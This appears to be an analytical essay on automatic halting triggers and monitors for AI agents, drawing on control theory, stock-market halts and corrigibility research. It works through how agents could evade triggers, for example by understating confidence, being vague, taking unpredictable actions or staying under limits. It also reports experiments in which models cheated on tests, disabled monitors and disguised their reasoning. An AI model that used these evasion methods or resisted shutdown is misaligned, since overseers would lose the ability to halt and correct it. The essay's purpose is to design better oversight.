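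1. The advanced controller proposes an action.
2. The decision module works out where that action could take the system before the next check.
3. If the backup could still keep the system safe from there, the module allows the action.
4. Otherwise, the module gives control to the backup.
5. Once the system is safe and stable again, the module can return control to the advanced controller.

The third step depends on the set of *recoverable states*. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines these as safe states from which the backup can guarantee that the system stays within the set. Because the system has inertia, the decision module has to switch to the backup before the system reaches the edge of this set.

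Suppose a warehouse cart is moving towards a wall at 4 metres per second, and its backup controller can brake at 2 metres per second squared. The cart needs *v*²/2*a* = 16/4 = 4 metres to stop. But the module checks only every half-second, and the advanced controller could accelerate the cart at up to 2 metres per second squared between checks. The cart would then cover 2.25 metres and reach 5 metres per second, from which it needs another 6.25 metres to stop. The module must therefore switch to the backup when the wall is less than 8.5 metres away.

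The backup can be very simple. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and then pulls up.

Simplex has two main weaknesses. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design guards only against faults in the advanced controller. If an operating-system fault crashes the backup or the decision module, the guarantee is lost. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that the switching rule depends on how well engineers have characterised the recoverable states.

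For the database migration, the backup could be a short script that cancels the current batch, releases the locks and points the website at the old table. A state is recoverable if the old table is intact and the script can still access it. Before each action, the monitor should check whether the script would still work if the action went wrong. Deleting the old table fails this check even if the agent correctly predicts what the deletion will do.

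### A backup for when the world model fails

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a similar switch for AI systems that have been proved safe using a mathematical model of the world. The proof may not hold if the model is wrong, so they suggest watching for observations that contradict the model and disabling the AI if any appear. Disabling some systems, such as the controller of a moving car, would be dangerous, so they also want a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state.

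The backup can't rely on the model that has just failed. In the driving example, the backup therefore has fewer safety requirements and makes weaker assumptions about its surroundings. A backup is harder to design for an agent that does many kinds of office work, because no single state is safe for all of them.

David Dalrymple went on to lead Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British public research funder. The programme aimed to show that AI could work in safety-critical settings with mathematical guarantees. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that he had stopped the selection of a team to develop specialised machine learning for the programme because general AI models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway.

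By mid-2026 the programme had moved further from its original plan. ARIA announced on its *Safeguarded AI* page that it would not go ahead with a second round of projects on physical systems, although first-round projects would finish. The programme now focuses on cybersecurity, with a £20 million call for teams to build software whose security computers can check by proof. In the programme's updated plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), new programme director Nora Ammann writes that early international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely. Her plan still includes checking observations against the model, and lists a controller with a monitor and a certified backup as a possible application. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

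### An accurate critic that made agents worse

Even a seemingly mild response can do more harm than the fault it is meant to correct. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a critic to estimate at each step whether an agent's run would fail. Its AUROC was 0.94, meaning it had a 94% chance of scoring a random example from a failing run above a random one from a successful run, where guessing would give 50%. This result is less certain than a test set of 1,372 examples would suggest, because the examples came from only 21 tasks.

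When the critic put the chance of failure above 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. On questions that required several searches, undoing actions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38% and Qwen-3-8B's from 57% to 53%, while GLM-4.7's stayed at 70%. All three did slightly worse with warnings than with undoing.

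An intervention can rescue a run that would have failed or spoil one that would have succeeded. Let *p* be the share of runs that fail without it, *r* the share of those that it rescues, and *d* the share of successful runs that it spoils. The success rate changes by

*pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*,

so the intervention helps only if *p* > *d*/(*r* + *d*). In a 50-task trial on simulated household chores, Vasudev and colleagues estimated *r* at 12% and *d* at 56%, which gives a threshold of 82%. Agents failed 89% of the time, so the formula predicted a benefit. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best of four versions raised Qwen's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. The prediction was right, but with so few successes in the trial, the estimate of *d* is rough.

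Even perfect forecasts, which would have limited interventions to runs that were going to fail, would have raised success on the search questions by only 4 to 8 percentage points. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was about to give a correct answer. Agents often abandoned that answer after being corrected and began unnecessary searches. With Qwen, success was 57% with no intervention, 51% with the critic, and 49% with random interventions at the same rate as the critic's.

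The study did not test halts, and a halt need not include a correction for the agent to absorb. But the formula still shows that when faults are rare, halting must seldom spoil normal runs. Suppose 0.1% of runs are faulty, and halting them saves half of those tasks. If the monitor also halts 1% of normal runs, it must spoil no more than about 5% of those it halts, or fewer tasks will succeed than with no monitor. The operator may accept a lower success rate to prevent damage, which the formula leaves out. To measure how often halting spoils normal runs, the operator can halt some at random, resume them, and compare their success rate with that of uninterrupted runs.

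### What stock markets have learned from halts

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to a 2013 order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Knight had installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, incoming orders activated an old function that no longer registered when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders. Knight made over four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

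The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, so even a halt after five minutes would probably have prevented most of it. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both purchases and short sales. If these built up evenly, they would have passed the limit within the first second.

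Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Nobody acted on the emails, which were not designed as alerts. Once trading went wrong, engineers tried to undo the change by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked. This activated the old function on those servers too and increased the losses. Undoing an agent's work before anyone knows the cause of a problem can also make the damage worse.

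The SEC already had a rule against this kind of failure. Its market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have automatic controls that reject orders exceeding preset credit or capital limits before they reach an exchange. The broker must control these checks directly, even when a customer sends the orders. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. An agent's operator can copy this design, which blocks an order before it has any effect and prevents the trader from changing the limit.

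Exchanges also halt trading when prices move too far. A common worry is the *magnet effect*, in which traders who fear being locked out hurry to sell as a halt approaches and so push prices towards the threshold. David Cho, Jeffrey Russell and colleagues (2003) found that prices on the Taiwan Stock Exchange accelerated towards the upper daily limit, and found weaker evidence of the same effect at the lower one. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute halt when a major share index moved by 5%, and closed the market for the day at 7%. On two of the first four days, the index reached the 7% threshold within minutes of trading resuming, and regulators then suspended the system.

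However, David Abad and Roberto Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect on the Spanish Stock Exchange, where reaching a limit led to a short auction. A review by exchanges and trading firms also found no significant magnet effect in the four US market halts of March 2020, though the exchanges were judging their own rules. A magnet effect is also hard to separate from bad news that would have moved prices anyway. The contrast between Spain and China suggests that a brief halt with a predictable restart gives people less reason to rush, but the two markets differ in many other ways.

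### Who may resume a run

The agent should not decide when to resume. Ideally, the person waiting for its output should not decide either, because they have a reason to assume that nothing is wrong. Whoever decides needs to know which actions took effect, why the trigger fired, and whether anything the agent started is still running. The agent's information may also be out of date. If it stopped overnight, it should list the files again and make a new prediction before it deletes anything.

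Ferrando warns against resetting a monitor after every blocked request. Some monitors reject everything after one violation, and a reset is the easiest way to get the agent working again. But it may also erase history that still matters, such as a manager's decision an hour ago to withdraw permission to touch the backup folder. Ferrando suggests a gate that checks each new request against the relevant history, and a separate log that keeps a record of the violation.

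A preset rule can allow the agent to resume automatically after a halt with a known harmless cause, for example if the system's records show that a nightly job deleted the extra files. The rule needs to limit the number of resumptions, because the agent can do the same damage again after each one. If the agent makes 1,000 wrong deletions before each halt, ten automatic resumptions bring the total to 11,000.

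Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the AI permission to run for a fixed period, after which it would shut down or enter a safe mode unless someone verified it again. A fault that no trigger detected would last only until the end of the period, but the AI would also stop regularly when nothing was wrong.

False alarms gradually undermine any of these rules. If there are 20 a day and each takes ten minutes to review, the reviewer spends over three hours on them. The reviewer will soon be tempted to resume runs without looking. The operator can check for this by recording how long each review takes and occasionally staging a harmless fault to see whether the reviewer finds it. Staff may also raise the threshold to get fewer alarms, so changing it should require new evidence from past runs and a second person's approval.

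Outsiders can provoke halts. Anyone able to add files to the log folder could put 40 old logs there and make the agent's prediction fail. They might do it to stop the work, to interrupt a migration when that does the most damage, or to annoy the operator into switching the monitor off. Halting only the affected task limits the disruption. The operator should be slow to exempt a recurring cause from triggering halts, because an attacker may be provoking them to get that exemption.

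## How an agent's incentives affect the triggers

Training can weaken a trigger without anyone intending it. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever a model's well-rewarded attempts at a task had in common. If a halt reduces the agent's reward, training favours attempts that the monitor did not halt, including some in which the agent still overused resources or caused unpredicted effects but did not set off the trigger.

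Suppose an agent is trained on the log-file task with a limit of 30 tool calls and earns a reward once the disk has enough free space. In some attempts it deletes the wrong files one at a time, and the monitor halts it before it frees enough space. In others it deletes the same files with a single command and earns the reward. Training makes the agent use the single command more often, so the monitor halts it less often even though it does more damage.

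This can happen even if the agent doesn't understand the trigger. An agent that does understand it has more options, and *The Law of Stop* (2026) treats this as what separates AI from ordinary engineered systems. A boiler, for example, can't study its safety valve and work out how to defeat it.

### Stating 98% instead of 99.5%

A prediction trigger is especially exposed to the agent's incentives, because the agent may supply the probability on which the trigger depends. Suppose training rewards predictions with a logarithmic score, so that a prediction stated with probability *q* scores ln *q* if it holds and ln(1 − *q*) if it fails. With no trigger, the agent maximizes its expected score by stating the probability it believes. Now suppose the monitor halts the agent only when a prediction stated at 99% or more fails, and each halt lowers the agent's score by *H*, perhaps because it loses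 reward for the unfinished task.

If the agent believes that a prediction has a 99.5% chance of holding and says so, its expected score is

0.995 ln 0.995 + 0.005 ln 0.005 ≈ −0.0315.

If it states 98% instead, its expected score is

0.995 ln 0.98 + 0.005 ln 0.02 ≈ −0.0397.

Understating loses the agent about 0.0082 units but avoids a 0.5% chance of a halt. If a halt loses the agent *H* units, avoiding that chance is worth 0.005*H*, so understating is worthwhile when *H* is more than about 1.64. Stating a figure just below 99% loses less, and is worthwhile when *H* is more than about 0.31. For comparison, a single failed prediction stated at 99.5% loses 5.3 units.

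The trigger then never fires, although the agent knows as much as before. An operator who checks calibration could notice this, because 40 of 2,000 predictions stated at 98% should fail and only about 10 would. But the agent could also state 98% for predictions that it believes at 96.5%. If it mixes these with the first kind in equal numbers, 98% of all the predictions come true, and the log looks perfectly calibrated.

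Lowering the trigger's cutoff to 95% means the agent loses more by evading it. The agent would have to state a probability below 95%, which benefits it only if it would lose more than about 6.9 units from a halt. But failed predictions stated at between 95% and 99% would also cause halts, and most of these would be false alarms.

An agent can also be vague about the effect instead of the probability. The prediction "Between 0 and 10,000 files will disappear" is almost certain to be correct, so it scores close to the maximum of zero and almost never causes a halt. To prevent this, the monitor can set the question and the possible answers, for example by asking for the probabilities of 0–9, 10–15, 16–50 and more than 50 deletions.

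These calculations show which way training pushes an agent, but not how far a real one would move.

### A predictor that halts do not affect

The simplest remedy, which a commenter suggested in the 2022 thread, is to take predictions from a separate model rewarded only for accuracy. A halt doesn't reduce this model's reward, so it has no incentive to report 98% when its estimate is 99.5%.

The predictor's reward also must not depend on how long the run lasts. Logarithmic scores are never positive, so a predictor trained on its total score does better if the run ends early. If it scores about −0.03 per prediction, a halt with 200 predictions left would make its total about 6 higher than if the run continued, and it could make a halt more likely by overstating its confidence. Scoring each prediction separately removes this incentive.

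Another problem arises if the predictor's forecasts influence which action the agent takes. Hudson (2025) notes in *Corrigibility Transformation* that a predictor rewarded for accuracy may steer the agent towards actions that are easy to predict. For example, emptying a whole folder has a more predictable result than picking out the old logs, so the predictor could earn more reward by forecasting bad results for the careful method. Hudson's solution is a zero-sum contest between two predictors, in which one gains only what the other loses. An action that is easier to predict helps both equally, so neither gains by steering the agent towards it.

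Separating the predictor from the acting agent does not change the agent's incentives. If halts still reduce its reward, the agent can choose actions that the predictor can't forecast confidently, such as running a long, obscure script instead of a simple command.

### Approval for uncertain actions

To close that gap, the operator can require a person's approval for any action without a confident prediction. An agent that supplies its own predictions can still avoid a halt by stating 98% confidence, but it then has to wait for approval, which lowers its score by *A* units.

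If the penalty for asking for approval (*A*) is exactly 1% of the penalty for a halt (*H*), the agent does best by reporting its confidence honestly. An agent that is more than 99% sure puts the chance of a halt below 1%, so it expects a smaller penalty from going ahead than from asking. If it is less sure than that, it prefers to ask. For example, if the penalty for a halt is 10 units, the penalty for asking should be 0.1. If the penalty for asking is higher, some agents will exaggerate their confidence to avoid it, and if it is lower, some will understate their confidence to get approval.

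This balance assumes that the person approves the action and that the monitor doesn't halt the agent if an approved action has an unexpected result. The operator also has to know how strongly the agent disvalues a halt, which is hard to measure in a trained model. Even a rough balance should help, because understating would then have consequences for the agent.

### Keeping halts out of training

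Developers might instead try to stop the agent learning from halts, for example by deleting halted runs from the training data. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), warn that this is likely to introduce a bias. Suppose a careful method completes a task 90% of the time. A reckless method completes it 60% of the time, and the monitor halts the other 40% of runs. With the halted runs deleted, the reckless method appears to work every time, so the agent learns to prefer it.

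Yudkowsky's wiki entry *Interruptibility*, on GreaterWrong, describes a better rule. After an interruption, training updates the agent as if it had received the reward it expected, so the halt doesn't change how the agent rates the method it was using.

If halts don't affect the agent's reward, the agent learns nothing from them, including caution. If its reward also doesn't depend on how much computation it uses, it will keep using too much and the monitor will keep halting it. To prevent this, the developer has to penalise the overuse directly, using evidence other than the halt.

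### Retraining until the test passes

Developers can select for evasion even when the training data contains no halts. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes that developers of early systems with roughly the ability of human experts test a model in several ways, find the cause of any warning sign, retrain the model and test it again. According to the post, each round selects somewhat for models that pass the tests. A model that passes only after many rounds may still be dangerous and merely good at evading them. The same applies to halting triggers, much as a commenter in the 2022 thread warned.

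If each revision has a 20% chance of removing the fault and a 1% chance of hiding it from the trigger, the first version to pass has about a 5% chance of still being faulty. If both chances are 1%, that figure rises to 50%. The first pass takes about 5 revisions on average in the first case and about 50 in the second, so a long series of failures makes it more likely that the version that finally passes is still faulty.

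According to the post, a large set of excellent and varied tests might keep working for thousands of rounds, while two or three tests could fail after a handful. These numbers are the author's judgements and were not measured. They are reasons to use halts to find the cause of a fault, and to keep in reserve some triggers that developers never use to choose between versions.

Fixed test scenarios can also leak into training data. *ShutdownMod* (2026) avoids this by inserting shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work, so researchers can keep making new tests from new recordings.

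### Indifference and the coin toss

Theorists have mostly studied the broader question of what kind of goal would leave an agent with no reason to resist shutdown. In most of their models, a person requests shutdown by pressing a button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) allows any kind of shutdown request, and *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests that because automated overseers can react faster than people, they may need permission to interrupt agents. But an automatic trigger fires under fixed conditions, which an agent can learn and bring about.

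In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. The AI could seize the detonator, so he looked for a way to make it indifferent to the explosion. Nate Soares and colleagues developed the idea in their 2015 paper *Corrigibility*. Their agent acts, sees whether its programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and acts again. If it values shutdown too little, it will give up some utility to prevent the press, and if it values shutdown too much, it will do the same to cause the press, perhaps by doing something alarming.

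Let *N* be the value of the normal task and *S* the value of shutting down as instructed. After a press, the agent receives *S* plus a correction that depends on its first action, *a*:

*f*(*a*) = E[*N* | no press, *a*] − E[*S* | press, *a*].

Here E is the expected value. The correction makes the two outcomes equally valuable in advance, so the agent won't give up anything to change the probability of a press.

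However, the agent now chooses its first action as if nobody will press the button. Suppose it receives 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent values building the arm at 10.

A trigger that halts an agent when its actions have unpredicted effects can encourage the agent to gamble if it is indifferent to being halted. Suppose the agent can free disk space by a safe method worth 5, or by a reckless command worth 10 that works one time in ten and otherwise destroys files and sets off the trigger. The agent ignores the nine in ten cases that end in a halt, so it compares 10 with 5 and runs the reckless command. The mathematics is the same whether a person or an automatic trigger halts the agent. The better the trigger detects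 bad outcomes, the more it encourages this agent to gamble.

Soares and colleagues also proved that the agent will not sacrifice anything, however small, to make the machines or sub-agents it creates obey a shutdown. For example, it would not make even one extra tool call to ensure that a halt also stopped a nightly clean-up on another server.

### Interrupting an agent while it learns

Orseau and Armstrong studied how interruptions affect learning. In their example, a warehouse robot gets a larger reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of the task, it may learn to stay indoors.

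"Safely Interruptible Agents" proposes temporarily overriding the agent's choice of action, so that the interruption looks like the agent's own decision. Whether this works depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning estimates an action's value using the best action available afterwards, even if the agent takes a different one, so a forced action doesn't distort its estimates. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the action the agent actually takes next, so it needs to be modified.

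This theory explicitly covers automatic halts, such as one that stops a robot at the edge of a cliff. But interruptions must not be certain while the agent is learning, because otherwise it might never find out what lies beyond the point where they occur. Their probability can rise towards 1 only gradually, so a hard limit that always stops the agent at $10 breaks this condition.

The guarantee for these algorithms also holds only in the long run, and only if the agent can get from any situation to any other. Deleting a file that has no backup violates that assumption. *The Veto Variable* (2026) stresses that the result applies to particular algorithms, not to deployed agents in general. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use to train language-model agents, are not safely interruptible without changes.

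### Agents that defer to a person

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) gave an agent a reason to accept shutdown. The agent's goal is to do what a person wants, but it is unsure what that is. If the person reaches for the switch, that suggests the planned action is bad, so the agent does better by letting them press it. Hudson objects that the agent must already be trying to serve the person's interests, and getting an agent to do that is an unsolved problem. The result can also fail when the agent or the person has only partial information.

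An automatic trigger gives this agent weaker evidence. Suppose only 8% of halts are justified, as in the earlier example of rare faults, and that ignoring a halt gains 10 if the alarm is false and loses 50 if the fault is real. The agent then expects to gain 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 50 = 5.2 by ignoring the halt. It would accept the halt only if the loss from a real fault were more than 115. The argument therefore extends to automatic halts only when the trigger is reliable or the possible loss is large.

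*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes deference the agent's highest priority, so the agent doesn't have to infer anything from the switch. The lower priorities are, in order, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible changes and doing the task. Their weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for a failure to defer. Nayebi proves that, in a single round, the agent's best choice is always to propose an action and wait for a person to answer ON or OFF. If training gets the goals slightly wrong, the bound on the chance of failure rises in proportion to the error.

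The theorem for many rounds is much weaker than it looks, because it applies only to agents that hardly plan ahead. It requires the smallest safety margin, which is at most the fourth weight, to exceed 2*γ*/(1 − *γ*) times the sum of the weights, where *γ* is the value of a reward in the next round relative to the same reward now. The weights add up to more than four times the fourth, so *γ* must be below 1/9.

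Software could answer ON or OFF in place of a person, since the proof that the agent waits doesn't depend on who replies. But Nayebi's proof that people benefit assumes the overseer answers OFF whenever an action is expected to do more harm than good, and a program that counts files can't judge that. The answer also comes before the action, so the model supports approval in advance more than halting the agent after an unexpected effect.

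### Agents that want to stop

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose making shutdown the agent's only final goal. The operator puts the shutdown button behind a barrier, such as a safe that only a skilled hacker could open, and offers access in return for useful work. If the agent learns to hack, it opens the safe and shuts itself down instead of using the skill elsewhere. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, suggests nesting a deliberately weak sandbox inside a much stronger one and putting the button between them.

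The agent carries out this halt itself, automatically. But the halt responds to dangerous abilities, not faults, so an agent that deletes 1,228 files by mistake wouldn't set it off. Combining it with ordinary triggers could be harmful, because an agent that wants to stop could waste money until it reaches its spending limit, or make a confident prediction and then delete something to make that prediction wrong.

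An agent might also acquire the goal of shutting down by accident. Goldstein and Robinson cite research that links shutdown-seeking to rewards that are always negative, such as logarithmic scores. They acknowledge that training could go wrong in other ways, for example by teaching the agent to value pressing the button instead of shutting down. The agent might then disable the button so that it could keep pressing it. Conitzer also worries that the safeguard becomes pointless if operators respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and restarting the agent.

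### A goal that accepts halts

Hudson's corrigibility transformation, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, comes closest to what a halting trigger requires. It lets the agent refuse shutdown without penalty, so the agent has no reason to try to disable the monitor. It rewards each action according to its value if the agent refused shutdown, whether or not the agent does refuse, and adds a small bonus for accepting shutdown.

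Suppose going straight to a target is worth 10 if the agent refuses shutdown, and taking a detour to disable the off-switch first lowers this to 9. With a bonus of 0.1, going straight and accepting shutdown earns 10.1, more than any other choice. The agent also has no reason to gamble on being halted. In the coin example, it values the arm at no more than 5, because it would still get tails half the time if it refused the shutdown.

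The proof covers interruptions partway through an action and any signal sent through a channel the designers have chosen, so it applies to automatic triggers. It assumes that disabling the monitor has at least some downside for the agent and that the agent's original goal doesn't include preserving that goal as an end in itself. The agent also needs to know the value of each action, which training can only approximate.

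Hudson tested the idea on three language models, using an automatic monitor. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. Their instructions warned that the monitor would read their reasoning and, if it detected an intention to cheat, shut them down before they could submit any code.

| Goal in the instructions | Cheated | Disabled the monitor | Tried to disguise their reasoning |
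|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the tests | 91.7% | Not told they could | 16.2% |
| Pass the tests, with the option to disable the monitor | 87.0% | 73.4% | 17.3% |
| Transformed version of the goal | 92.2% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

The transformed goal almost eliminated attempts to escape the monitor, but the models cheated as often as before. Fewer escape attempts are still useful because a monitor can halt an agent that cheats openly, but the developer has to correct the cheating separately. Hudson changed only the instructions, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model trained on the transformed goal would behave the same way.

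### Mistakes and deliberate evasion

Some theorists' arguments imply that triggers are useful mainly against mistakes. Soares and colleagues compare restraining a badly motivated agent to fitting a cooling element in a toaster that burns bread. They think it unwise to build an agent that wants to resist and then rely on it being unable to, because an agent more intelligent than people might find a way. Conitzer adds that designers may not know what to look for, especially if an AI is trying to avoid detection. An agent that learns its resource limit can also stay just below it. In the earlier example, the median run cost $2 and the limit was $12.90, so in a typical run the agent could spend almost $11 on something else without reaching the limit.

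The opposing view is that several different safeguards can constrain even a hostile agent. In its post, Anthropic expects that about half a dozen safeguards could be good enough that no system of roughly human-expert ability would evade them all at once. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that a capable agent may resist shutdown and advises developers to build stop mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop.

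Prediction records with an approval rule give this view some support. If an agent planning a harmful action predicts the harm honestly, its plan is in the record. If it confidently predicts something else, the result sets off the trigger. If it claims to be unsure, it needs approval. The agent can still succeed if nobody reads the record, if the harm falls outside what the monitor measures, or if the person approving the action is careless. Because a halt comes too late to stop a single damaging action, the triggers mainly restrict plans that need many visible steps.

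Much of the disagreement is about how capable the agent is. In its post, Anthropic expects its approach to become unreliable with systems that are much better than people at reasoning about AI safety, because they might get around the safeguards in ways no human tester would think of.
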